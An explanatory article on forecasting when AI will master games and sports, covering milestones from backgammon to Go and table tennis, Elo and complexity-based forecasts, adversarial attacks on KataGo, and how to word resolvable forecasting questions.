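# Forecasting which games and sports AI will master next

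## Games as milestones of AI progress

A game milestone is a specific achievement by a machine at a game or sport, such as beating the world chess champion in a match. People can forecast its date and later check the forecast. Computer scientists have set such targets since about 1950. Programs have since beaten champions at backgammon, chess, Go and Stratego, and in 2026 a robot began to beat professionals at table tennis. Forecasts have sometimes been far off. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, some people believed that machines would need another century to master Go, but in 2016 a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, beat one of the best players in the world.

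A milestone is a single problem, in one environment and under stated constraints, at the edge of what current methods can do. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) uses "benchmark" for a set of test cases that probe different abilities of a program, and "competition" for a contest that ranks programs under agreed winning criteria. Volz and Naujoks regret that researchers can learn so little from milestones, since usually only one program has ever passed the test and rerunning it costs too much. The narrowness of a milestone is convenient for forecasters, because a single event either happens by a given date or doesn't.

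### Why researchers chose games

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) gave four reasons for starting with chess. The rules and the goal are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve. People generally think that skilful chess requires thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Chess also proceeds in discrete steps, which suits a digital computer. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, granted that the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would lead to machines that route telephone calls, translate languages or make simple military decisions.

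Nine years later Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, preferred checkers because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on how a program might learn. His requirements overlapped with Shannon's, but he added some practical ones. The activity should have an intermediate sign of progress (in checkers, the count of pieces) as well as a final goal, there should be existing human knowledge to test the program against, and many people should know the activity so that they can follow what the program is doing. Samuel also liked having human opponents, who added "spice" and gave doubters a convincing demonstration. He noted that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules. Results in games may therefore not carry over to them.

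Video games brought further advantages. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper by DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, points out that commercial games are designed outside the laboratory to be difficult and interesting for people, so a researcher cannot quietly adjust the problem to suit an algorithm. A game also runs identically on anyone's computer, and a popular one has highly skilled human players to compare an AI with.

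Games are also easy to repeat. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that a computer can get through millions of simple board games per second, and that a game's score gives weak players some credit and strong players much more, so small improvements show up. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) makes a similar case for video games, which cost little to start using and which a researcher can run many thousands of times in quick succession. Repetition has become more important as programs have come to learn from experience rather than rely on rules that a programmer wrote. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) released a simulator for a small online strategy game that produces over 40 million frames per second on one GPU.

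### Information, search and learning

In a game of perfect information, every player sees the whole state of the game and all earlier moves. Chess and Go are the standard examples. Shannon contrasted chess with Kriegspiel, a variant in which neither player sees the other's pieces. Kriegspiel, poker and Stratego are games of imperfect information, also called hidden information. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player sets out 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it attacks or is attacked.

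Hidden information changes what makes a move good. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the right thing to do in chess is conceptually simple, which is to pick the move that leads to the most valuable position. When information is hidden, a move's value also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces, because that determines what the opponent can infer. For example, a player who bluffs more often teaches the opponent to expect it, which makes each bluff less effective, as Zewe (2026) explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

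Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Shannon described the basic procedure. The program needs a function f that gives any position a rough score, for instance by counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracting the opponent's total. Looking one move and one reply ahead, White then chooses the move i that achieves

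max over i of ( min over j of f(position after move i and reply j) ).

In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves. If Black answers each with the reply worst for White, the resulting scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. White cannot just aim for the highest-scoring position found by looking ahead because, as Samuel observed, reaching it would require the opponent's cooperation.

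Shannon showed that a chess program cannot, in practice, play perfectly by searching to the end of the game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs therefore stop searching early and rely on the estimate f. In some games, such as backgammon, they must stop very early. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) calculated that the 21 possible dice rolls, each playable in about 20 ways, multiply the possibilities by about 400 at every turn, so he built a program that relied on evaluation instead of search.

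Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes actions, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. In StarCraft II, the simplest reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The system receives it only when the game ends, thousands of actions after the choices that may have decided the result. Much of the difficulty is working out which of those choices deserve the credit.

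Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent at its own level. Samuel used an early form of it in his checkers program, which could play both sides, and found it especially useful in the first stages of learning. According to Smithsonian magazine, DeepMind's AlphaZero became the strongest chess player in the world after teaching itself for four hours.

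A game-playing system can use self-play alone or combine it with search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, which reached the level of human experts at Stratego through self-play without search. Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, surpassed the best humans by learning through self-play and also searching during games, after estimating the opponent's hidden pieces.

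### Elo ratings

Forecasters often follow playing strength through Elo ratings, which carry the name of the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If A is rated 200 points above B, then (Rb − Ra)/400 is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and A's expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Equal players each have an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to about 91%. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players whose results produced it.

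The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from results. Ataraxos scored 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer, which is 17 points out of 20, or 85%. That corresponds to a rating lead of about 300 points, though 20 games give only a rough estimate. Ratings are useful for prediction because they show gradual progress, not just whether a program has beaten the champion. A program's rating may rise for years before that match, and anyone can plot the rise.

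### Milestones from 1979 to 2026

Several of the table's sources come from the people who built the machines. Berliner wrote the backgammon program himself, the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* covers a match that its own program played, and the table tennis results come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Libratus, reported its win in *Science* in 2018. The half marathon times, which are compared with a human world record, come from China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

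| Year | Game or sport | System | Human opponent | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Backgammon | BKG 9.8 | Luigi Villa, world champion | Won 7–1 | Berliner |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Took the title when Tinsley withdrew ill after six draws | University of Alberta |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Won the match | Volz and Naujoks |
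| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol, a world champion | Won the match | Smithsonian magazine |
| 2017 | Poker (two-player no-limit hold'em) | Libratus | Top professionals | Won | Brown and Sandholm |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Online players | Reached Grandmaster rank, above 99.8% of players | Smithsonian magazine |
| 2025 | Stratego | Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Sokota and colleagues |
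| 2026 | Table tennis | Ace | Eight professionals | Beat seven of them | Sony AI |
| 2026 | Half marathon | Flash | Jacob Kiplimo's record of 57:20 | 50:26 | China Today |

### Who uses the milestones

Laboratories use game milestones to choose targets. During the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the company cared about games only so far as they were "useful as a testbed" for its algorithms (Groden, 2016, *Google's Artificial Intelligence Project May Start Playing Video Games*). He named StarCraft as a possible next step because its players must decide with partial information. Laboratories want games somewhat beyond their present methods, and StarCraft II qualified because even amateurs could beat the best programs in 2017, according to Vinyals and colleagues. The famous milestones are therefore a poor sample of games in general, since somebody chose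 them as hard but reachable. For a forecaster, a laboratory's choice of target is also evidence that insiders think AI may master the game soon.

Researchers who survey AI specialists want questions that every respondent will read in the same way. "When will a program beat the best human at this game?" is much clearer than "When will machines be intelligent?" The answer may also be known within a few years, so researchers can assess the respondents' judgment long before they can check predictions about larger matters.

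Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members assign probabilities to future events and are scored afterwards, depend even more on clear wording. Each question needs rules for its resolution, the decision on whether the event has happened. Games look ideal for this, although people still argue over what should count as a win.

### What bears on the date

The size of a game predicts less than one might expect about when AI will master it, though it is the property people usually consider first. Berliner put the complexity of backgammon close to that of checkers, yet the backgammon milestone came fifteen years earlier, partly because the dice allow a weaker player to win a short match. Measures of size also depend on counting conventions. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues gave about 10^8 possible actions at each step, while their DeepMind colleague David Silver later gave 10^26.

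Games differ more sharply in how much information they hide. A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, few enough for a program to reason about them all. Stratego allows more than 10^33 arrangements of the pieces. According to Sokota and colleagues, the methods that had worked for poker needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew, which made them impractical for Stratego.

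Fast play can help either the human or the computer. StarCraft II runs in real time, advancing up to 22.4 times a second, which leaves little time for the long searches that suit chess. But a computer also reacts faster than a person. Professionals sometimes exceed 500 actions per minute, and a program without a limit could go far beyond that.

Adding players to a game gives an AI more to coordinate and more to guess. Brown and Sandholm reported a superhuman program for two-player poker in 2018 and one for multiplayer poker in 2019. Robot soccer has taken longer just to field full teams. Smith (2026), in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, reported that teams from Bremen and Leipzig played the first eleven-a-side humanoid game that year at RoboCup, an international robotics competition.

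A robot can't practice as quickly or easily as a program that plays only in software. Sony AI trained its table tennis robot, Ace, in simulation, but still needed shots from real matches against strong players to make the simulation realistic. Its engineers also took more than 4 kg off the robot and fitted stronger motors to reach professional level. But hardware can improve very quickly. In Beijing's 2025 half marathon for humanoid robots, only six teams finished, all in more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. A year later the winner ran about three times as fast and steered itself, though remote-controlled robots could still enter (Jones, 2026, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*).

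Finally, progress on a game depends on someone paying for the attempt. The 2026 winner in Beijing came from Honor, a smartphone maker (Fortune, 2026), and Sony AI met its own deadline of April 2026 for a first win over a ranked professional. Other games lack a sponsor. Smithsonian magazine suggested in 2019 that machines could probably dominate Monopoly or Settlers of Catan, but research was already moving on to video games. Large budgets do not guarantee success. Earlier industrial work on Stratego took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computation without overtaking the best humans, which Ataraxos then did for a few thousand dollars. Straka and colleagues trained their superhuman Generals.io player in seven days on four GPUs. A university group can afford an attempt on that scale, and a forecaster who watches only the large laboratories will miss it.

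## What counts as mastering a game

The date when AI masters a game depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. That May and June, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future effects of AI, asked machine-learning researchers about further milestones, including a program that wins at Go with less playing time in training. The median respondent gave this an even chance of happening within 8.5 years. Levermore (2023), who checked the survey's predictions against events, judged that it had not happened by February 2023.

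### From a single win to a complete solution

Beating a champion once is the easiest standard to meet, and a player can do it by luck. A player who wins only 10% of games against a champion has a 41% chance of winning at least one game out of five (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41). Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported that Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in their fourth game after losing the first three. He lost the match 4–1, but both players would have met a single-win standard.

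A long winning record is better evidence of mastery. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that the program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A program with a true win rate of 86% would win 20 games in a row only about one time in twenty, so ELF OpenGo's rate was probably higher. But a record like this covers only the kinds of position that professionals normally play.

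A stricter standard is that nobody knows a way to beat the program. Game theorists measure this with exploitability, which is how much more a perfectly prepared opponent could win against a given strategy than they would if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, but any opponent that regularly beats the program gives a minimum value for it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, two perfect players would average 0.5 each. An opponent that wins 97% of its games would therefore show that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

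The strictest standard is a complete solution, a strategy that guarantees the best achievable outcome however the opponent plays. A program can seem close to this standard and still be well short of it. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that when Romein and Bal used a database of perfect play to check two leading programs for Awari, a board game, the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. People had assumed both were almost perfect. Analyses at KataGo Books show that KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, misjudges some positions even on a 7×7 board. In *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that he thinks a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than about 14 points on the full 19×19 board, but nobody can check that estimate without a complete solution.

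### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they remove any group of opposing stones that they surround completely. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger at Go than any human. Wang and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's weights.

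The first adversary exploited the rule that two passes in a row end a game of Go. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. The exploit is arguably a technicality, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it.

Training against the restricted version produced a more serious attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, although a human could easily avoid the trap. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

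These adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they are poor Go players and lose even to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because Elo always makes the higher-rated player the favourite.

People can carry out the ring attack too. In February 2023, news broke that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. A 2022 forecasting question about when a human would next beat a top Go program would have had to resolve then, whether or not its writer had this kind of win in mind.

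KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then adapted the adversary to the new version, raising its win rate from 0% to 92% with only 8% of the computation spent on the defence. They also found an unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

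Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. A new attacker still beat the resulting version of KataGo, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

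| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Tseng and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
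| May 2024, with further such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

All these settings search more than the 64 positions per move that Tseng and colleagues treat as enough for superhuman play. The defences helped somewhat, especially when KataGo searched longer, but losing 42% of games to an attacker that plays bad Go is still a serious weakness.

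Morse said in 2026 that the ring attack no longer works, because the developer has trained KataGo on the positions it misjudged, but he believes that many other weaknesses exist. Earlier patches had also stopped the known attack, and each time a newly trained opponent was needed to find the next one. A program can therefore meet the "no known way to be beaten" standard and fail it a month later. A usable milestone would specify how hard the testers must try, such as requiring that no adversary trained with a tenth of the program's computation wins more than 5% of games.

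### Conditions that move the date

The same program can pass or fail depending on the input it receives. A program that receives exact data from the game doesn't need to recognise anything on a screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II under limits on its view and its rate of actions, and Elon Musk's League of Legends challenge would have the machine watch the monitor through a camera. Volz and Naujoks cite an argument that no contest between people and machines can be fair in every respect, partly because the two use such different interfaces. A forecast question has to specify which differences are acceptable. For a race between robots and people, it should also specify whether a person may steer the robot by remote control.

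Volz and Naujoks point out that a result under one time limit does not necessarily carry over to another. This applies even within one program, as the original ring attack succeeded less often when KataGo searched longer.

AI can master a game sooner if the rules are simplified. In variants of Connect 4 on small boards, a program can play perfectly by searching every continuation, but on larger boards it runs out of computing power. Scoring rules can matter as much as board size. The passing trick beat KataGo only because, under the rules used, KataGo got no credit for territory that still had a few doomed enemy stones in it.

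### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He lost the first and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Seoul Shinmun's (서울신문) *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) called the result a "human triumph" over the AI god of Go. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, although PC Gamer had covered Pelrine's 14 wins three years earlier.

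Both headlines omit Shin's two-stone handicap. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point for starting second, instead of the about 7.5 points that would be fair in an even game. Morse values the whole advantage at about 18 points.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds for each move, according to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, so the conditions were meant to give each side a roughly equal chance. A 2–1 result under these conditions gives some indication of how large the gap between the players is, but little indication of which one is stronger.

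If Shin began 18 points ahead, his winning margins of 4.5 and 11.5 points mean that KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. Shin gave up some of those points deliberately to simplify the position while he was ahead. Morse admiringly called the third game's margin "absolutely absurd", but he doubts that Shin could have kept the game close without the extra stone.

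Still, Shin did better than earlier games would suggest. Morse says FineArt, another Go program, wins about 90% of casual online games in which it gives professionals two stones. At those odds, Shin would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two games out of three. However, FineArt's opponents get only one minute per move, and KataGo was apparently playing without its handicap mode. In that mode, it uses a network trained against copies of KataGo that search less, so it tries aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may fail to answer. Morse thinks KataGo could have won the second game in handicap mode.

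The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Next time, they may turn on handicap mode and let KataGo search for moves during its opponent's turn. Forecasters will need to know those settings before predicting the 2027 result.

### Agent57 and "all Atari games"

The 2016 survey also asked when it would be feasible for AI to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". It defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. In 2020 DeepMind announced that a single system, Agent57, had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set.

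In *Atari early* (Grace, 2020), Katja Grace, who worked on the survey, considered whether Agent57's results met the survey's criteria. For at least 49 of the games, the human baseline came from a professional tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. Grace easily found higher scores online for a few games, so the baseline was well below the best human play, but the survey had asked only about testers. She also thought, with less confidence, that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge.

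"All Atari games" was harder to judge, because hundreds of games exist for the Atari 2600 alone and Agent57 had played 57. But researchers had picked 50 of those at random from a list of eligible games, so Grace saw no reason to expect the other games to be much harder. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, and suggested waiting a few weeks in case someone found a flaw in the result.

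Three years later Levermore marked the same item as false. He counted a milestone only if an AI system had publicly achieved it, because he could not know what laboratories could do in private. Agent57's success on 57 games leaves hundreds of others undemonstrated under that rule, but under the survey's definition a judge may infer that a leading laboratory could manage the rest within a year. Judges who agree about everything Agent57 did can therefore reach different verdicts. Levermore acknowledged that his judgments were somewhat subjective, and he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for how many of the 32 milestones had been met.

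The choice affects how good the forecasters look. Levermore scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. His method treated the Atari forecast as a 10% chance, so the squared gap is 0.1^2, or 0.01, if the milestone was unmet and 0.9^2, or 0.81, if it was met. Changing this one verdict from unmet to met would raise the average over all 32 milestones from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 that a forecaster would score by always saying 50%.

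### Writing a milestone that two judges would resolve alike

A question writer can prevent most of these disputes by settling the following points in advance:

- the exact game, including its version, board size and scoring rules;
- the human opponent, by name or by ranking on a given date, and how much practice that person gets;
- the number of games and the score required, or, for a claim that nobody can beat the program, how much effort the testers must make;
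- what the machine sees, how fast it may act, and whether a person may help it;
- any handicap, each side's thinking time, and the machine's hardware and settings;
- any limit on training;
- whether someone must do it in public or a judge may decide that it is feasible;
- the deadline, who decides, and what happens if nobody tries.

If an event happens a week after the deadline, a forecaster who gave it a high probability scores badly despite being nearly right. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Forecasting AI Progress* by collecting three probabilities or dates from each respondent and fitting a curve through them, which gives a probability for every date. A question writer can get much of the same benefit by asking about several deadlines.

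For a rematch in Go, the question might be: "Will a professional player beat KataGo in a public match of at least three games before 1 January 2028? The match must use a 19×19 board, alternating colours, no handicap stones and 7.5 points of compensation for White. KataGo must have at least 20 seconds per move on the hardware used in July 2026. If nobody holds such a match, the answer is no."

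## Chess, Go and other games where nothing is hidden

For games where both players see everything, forecasters have mostly relied on the size of the game and the rising strength of the best programs. Both methods gave sensible answers for chess. For Go, the size of the game correctly suggested a longer wait than for chess, but a forecaster who extended the trend in strength in early 2015 could have predicted AlphaGo's win three years too late or fourteen, depending on the scale used to measure strength.

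### Measuring the size of a game

The state-space complexity of a game is the number of legal positions players can reach from the start. Its game-tree complexity is roughly the number of lines of play a program would have to examine to work out the result by looking ahead to the end. If a player has an average of b legal moves per turn and a game lasts d moves, counting each player's turn separately, the game tree has about b^d lines.

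Shannon's 10^120 for chess was an early estimate of this kind. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, took 35 legal moves and a length of 80. Since 35 is about 10^1.544,

35^80 ≈ 10^(80 × 1.544) ≈ 10^123.

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a typical game lasts 150 moves, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360, possible games. These are loose estimates. Assuming 211 moves instead of 150 gives about 10^506, an increase by a factor of 10^146, which is larger than the whole estimate for chess.

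A program doesn't have to look at every line of play. Once it has found one good move, it can reject another as soon as it sees one strong reply, without checking the rest. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, at best cuts the number of moves that matter at each step to about the square root of b, or about 6 for chess and 16 for Go. The figure for chess fits an estimate cited in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) that a chess program needs to run six times faster to look one move further ahead.

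### Where size predicted well and where it misled

Hsu (2015), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, lists the complexity of many board games. Here are five of them, in order of game-tree complexity.

| Game | Positions | Game tree | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | Program took the world title in 1994 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | Program beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 |
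| Go-moku | 10^105 | 10^70 | Solved in 1992 |
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | Program beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | Program beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |

The number of possible positions in a game correctly predicts the order in which AI mastered checkers, chess and Go, but it is a poor guide to go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. Go-moku has vastly more positions than chess, yet Allis solved two versions of it in 1992, before any program could beat the world chess champion. A player with four in a row threatens to win at once, so the opponent has hardly any choice of reply. Allis's program searched for chains of such threats and could ignore nearly everything else on the board.

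Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) surveyed solved games and concluded that the size of the game tree is a better guide than the number of positions, at least for complete solutions. There are exceptions. Othello has a larger tree than checkers, but by 1994 several Othello programs clearly outplayed the best humans, while the checkers champion Marion Tinsley had recently defended his title against Chinook with 4 wins, 2 losses and 33 draws. Chinese chess is only slightly larger than chess, but its programs lagged behind, which Allis thought was mainly because fewer people had worked on them.

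Experts who considered more than a game's size did fairly well. In 1990 Allis and two colleagues predicted that in 2000 programs would be better than the best humans at checkers and Othello, equal to the world champion at chess, and still at amateur level in full-size Go. All of that happened. They also expected somebody to have solved go-moku by then, despite its 10^105 positions.

### Chess ratings and computing power

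Forecasters can rank games by size, but they can't use size to predict when AI will master them, so they turned to Elo ratings. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average chess club player at about 1500 and a player of national standard above 2000.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 points per doubling (242 × log10(2)).

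Other estimates are similar. In the 1970s, the builder of the chess machine Belle ran matches between versions of it that differed only in how many moves ahead they looked. Each extra move added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000. If looking one move further ahead requires six times the speed, 200 points per move is about 77 points per doubling of speed. The team that built Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, assumed 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

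These figures probably overstate hardware's contribution. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings, whereas Grace attributed only about half of the progress to it. Software improved over the same decades, so comparing ratings with computing power alone attributes some gains from better programming to hardware. One study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC.

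To forecast a date, one divides the remaining gap by the yearly gain:

years to wait = (target rating − current rating) / points gained per year.

In 1994 Allis rated the best program, Deep Thought, at 2550, while Garry Kasparov's rating was around 2800. Grace found that programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. At that rate the 250-point gap would have closed in 1999, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

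IBM beat the trend by building a much bigger machine. It planned Deep Blue as the equivalent of 1,000 Deep Thoughts, which is about ten doublings. At 60 points per doubling, the new machine would reach 3150. But adding processors usually helps less than making one processor faster, and Grace found later estimates of 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of machines. Even at 30 points per doubling, Deep Blue would reach 2850, just above Kasparov. It beat him 3½–2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, although six games are too few to measure the true gap well. Anyone who knew IBM's plans could have made a better forecast than one based on the trend alone.

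The steady rise continued after the match. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest departure from a straight line came in 2008, when ratings jumped by about four years' worth of progress. That year, the list's organisers moved to faster computers and a much stronger version of the program Rybka appeared. The list covers programs running on standard hardware, not special machines like Deep Blue.

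The Princeton CITP blog post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used the straight-line rise in chess Elo ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing may bring much slower growth in ability. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is itself exponential. They had a point, since every additional 400 points in the gap between two players multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The dispute is about what "ability" means and doesn't change the predicted date of a win.

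### Why Go programs stayed weak

Bouzy, Cazenave and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Games* that counting pieces works well enough for judging a position in chess but is nearly useless in Go, where every stone is the same and most stay on the board. The score in Go depends on which groups will survive and what territory they will enclose, and a stone on the far side of the board may settle that many moves later. Programmers tried to write rules for judging this but had little success. Searching deeper couldn't make up for it, because after one move by each player there are about 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go.

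Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer Go tournament played against young trainee professionals, who gave it a handicap. In one year the best program cut the handicap it needed from seventeen stones to thirteen. In another three years there was no progress.

In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the need to write an evaluation. To judge a position, the program plays random moves from it until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner. One random game is poor evidence, but thousands of them show which moves tend to lead to wins. The program also builds a tree of the positions it has tried and spends more of its time on promising ones. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of

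w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. The first part favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tested. Suppose c is 1, move A has won 60 games out of 100, and move B has won 5 out of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. After each random game, it updates the counts for every position along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most.

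Go programs improved quickly. Go players rank weaker amateurs in kyu grades, which count down to 1, and stronger ones in dan grades, which count up. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone. By Hsu's account, the best programs were between 4 and 1 kyu in 2008, 1 dan in 2010 and 3 dan in 2011. In March 2012 the program Zen beat a top-ranked professional with a handicap of five stones and then with four.

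Then progress seemed to stall. In lecture slides dated 22 October 2015, Hsu wrote that there had been no major breakthrough in Go since 2012. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 that month, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016.

### Extending the Go trend from early 2015

A forecaster in early 2015 could have measured the gap to Lee Sedol in Elo points. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, put Lee at around 3500. The weakest version of AlphaGo was at about 2200, only slightly above Zen and its rival Crazy Stone, so 2200 is a generous figure for the best program of early 2015. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 84 points a year on average. The forecast is therefore

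(3500 − 2200) / 84 ≈ 15.5 years,

or the middle of 2030. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, about 14 years earlier. The average of 84 points also includes AlphaGo and its successors, so a forecaster limited to older results would probably have been further off.

Measuring progress in handicap stones leads to a very different forecast. Grace found in 2013 that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year for three decades. Zen was about four stones behind top professionals in March 2012, so the gap should have closed in 2016. A forecaster who thought the gap was still four stones in early 2015 would have predicted 2019. Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in four years.

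| Starting point | Assumed progress | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita's trend, 2011 | His fitted line | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Four stones behind, March 2012 | One stone a year | 2016 | None |
| Four stones behind, early 2015 | One stone a year | 2019 | 3 years too late |
| 1,300 Elo points behind, early 2015 | 84 points a year | 2030 | 14 years too late |

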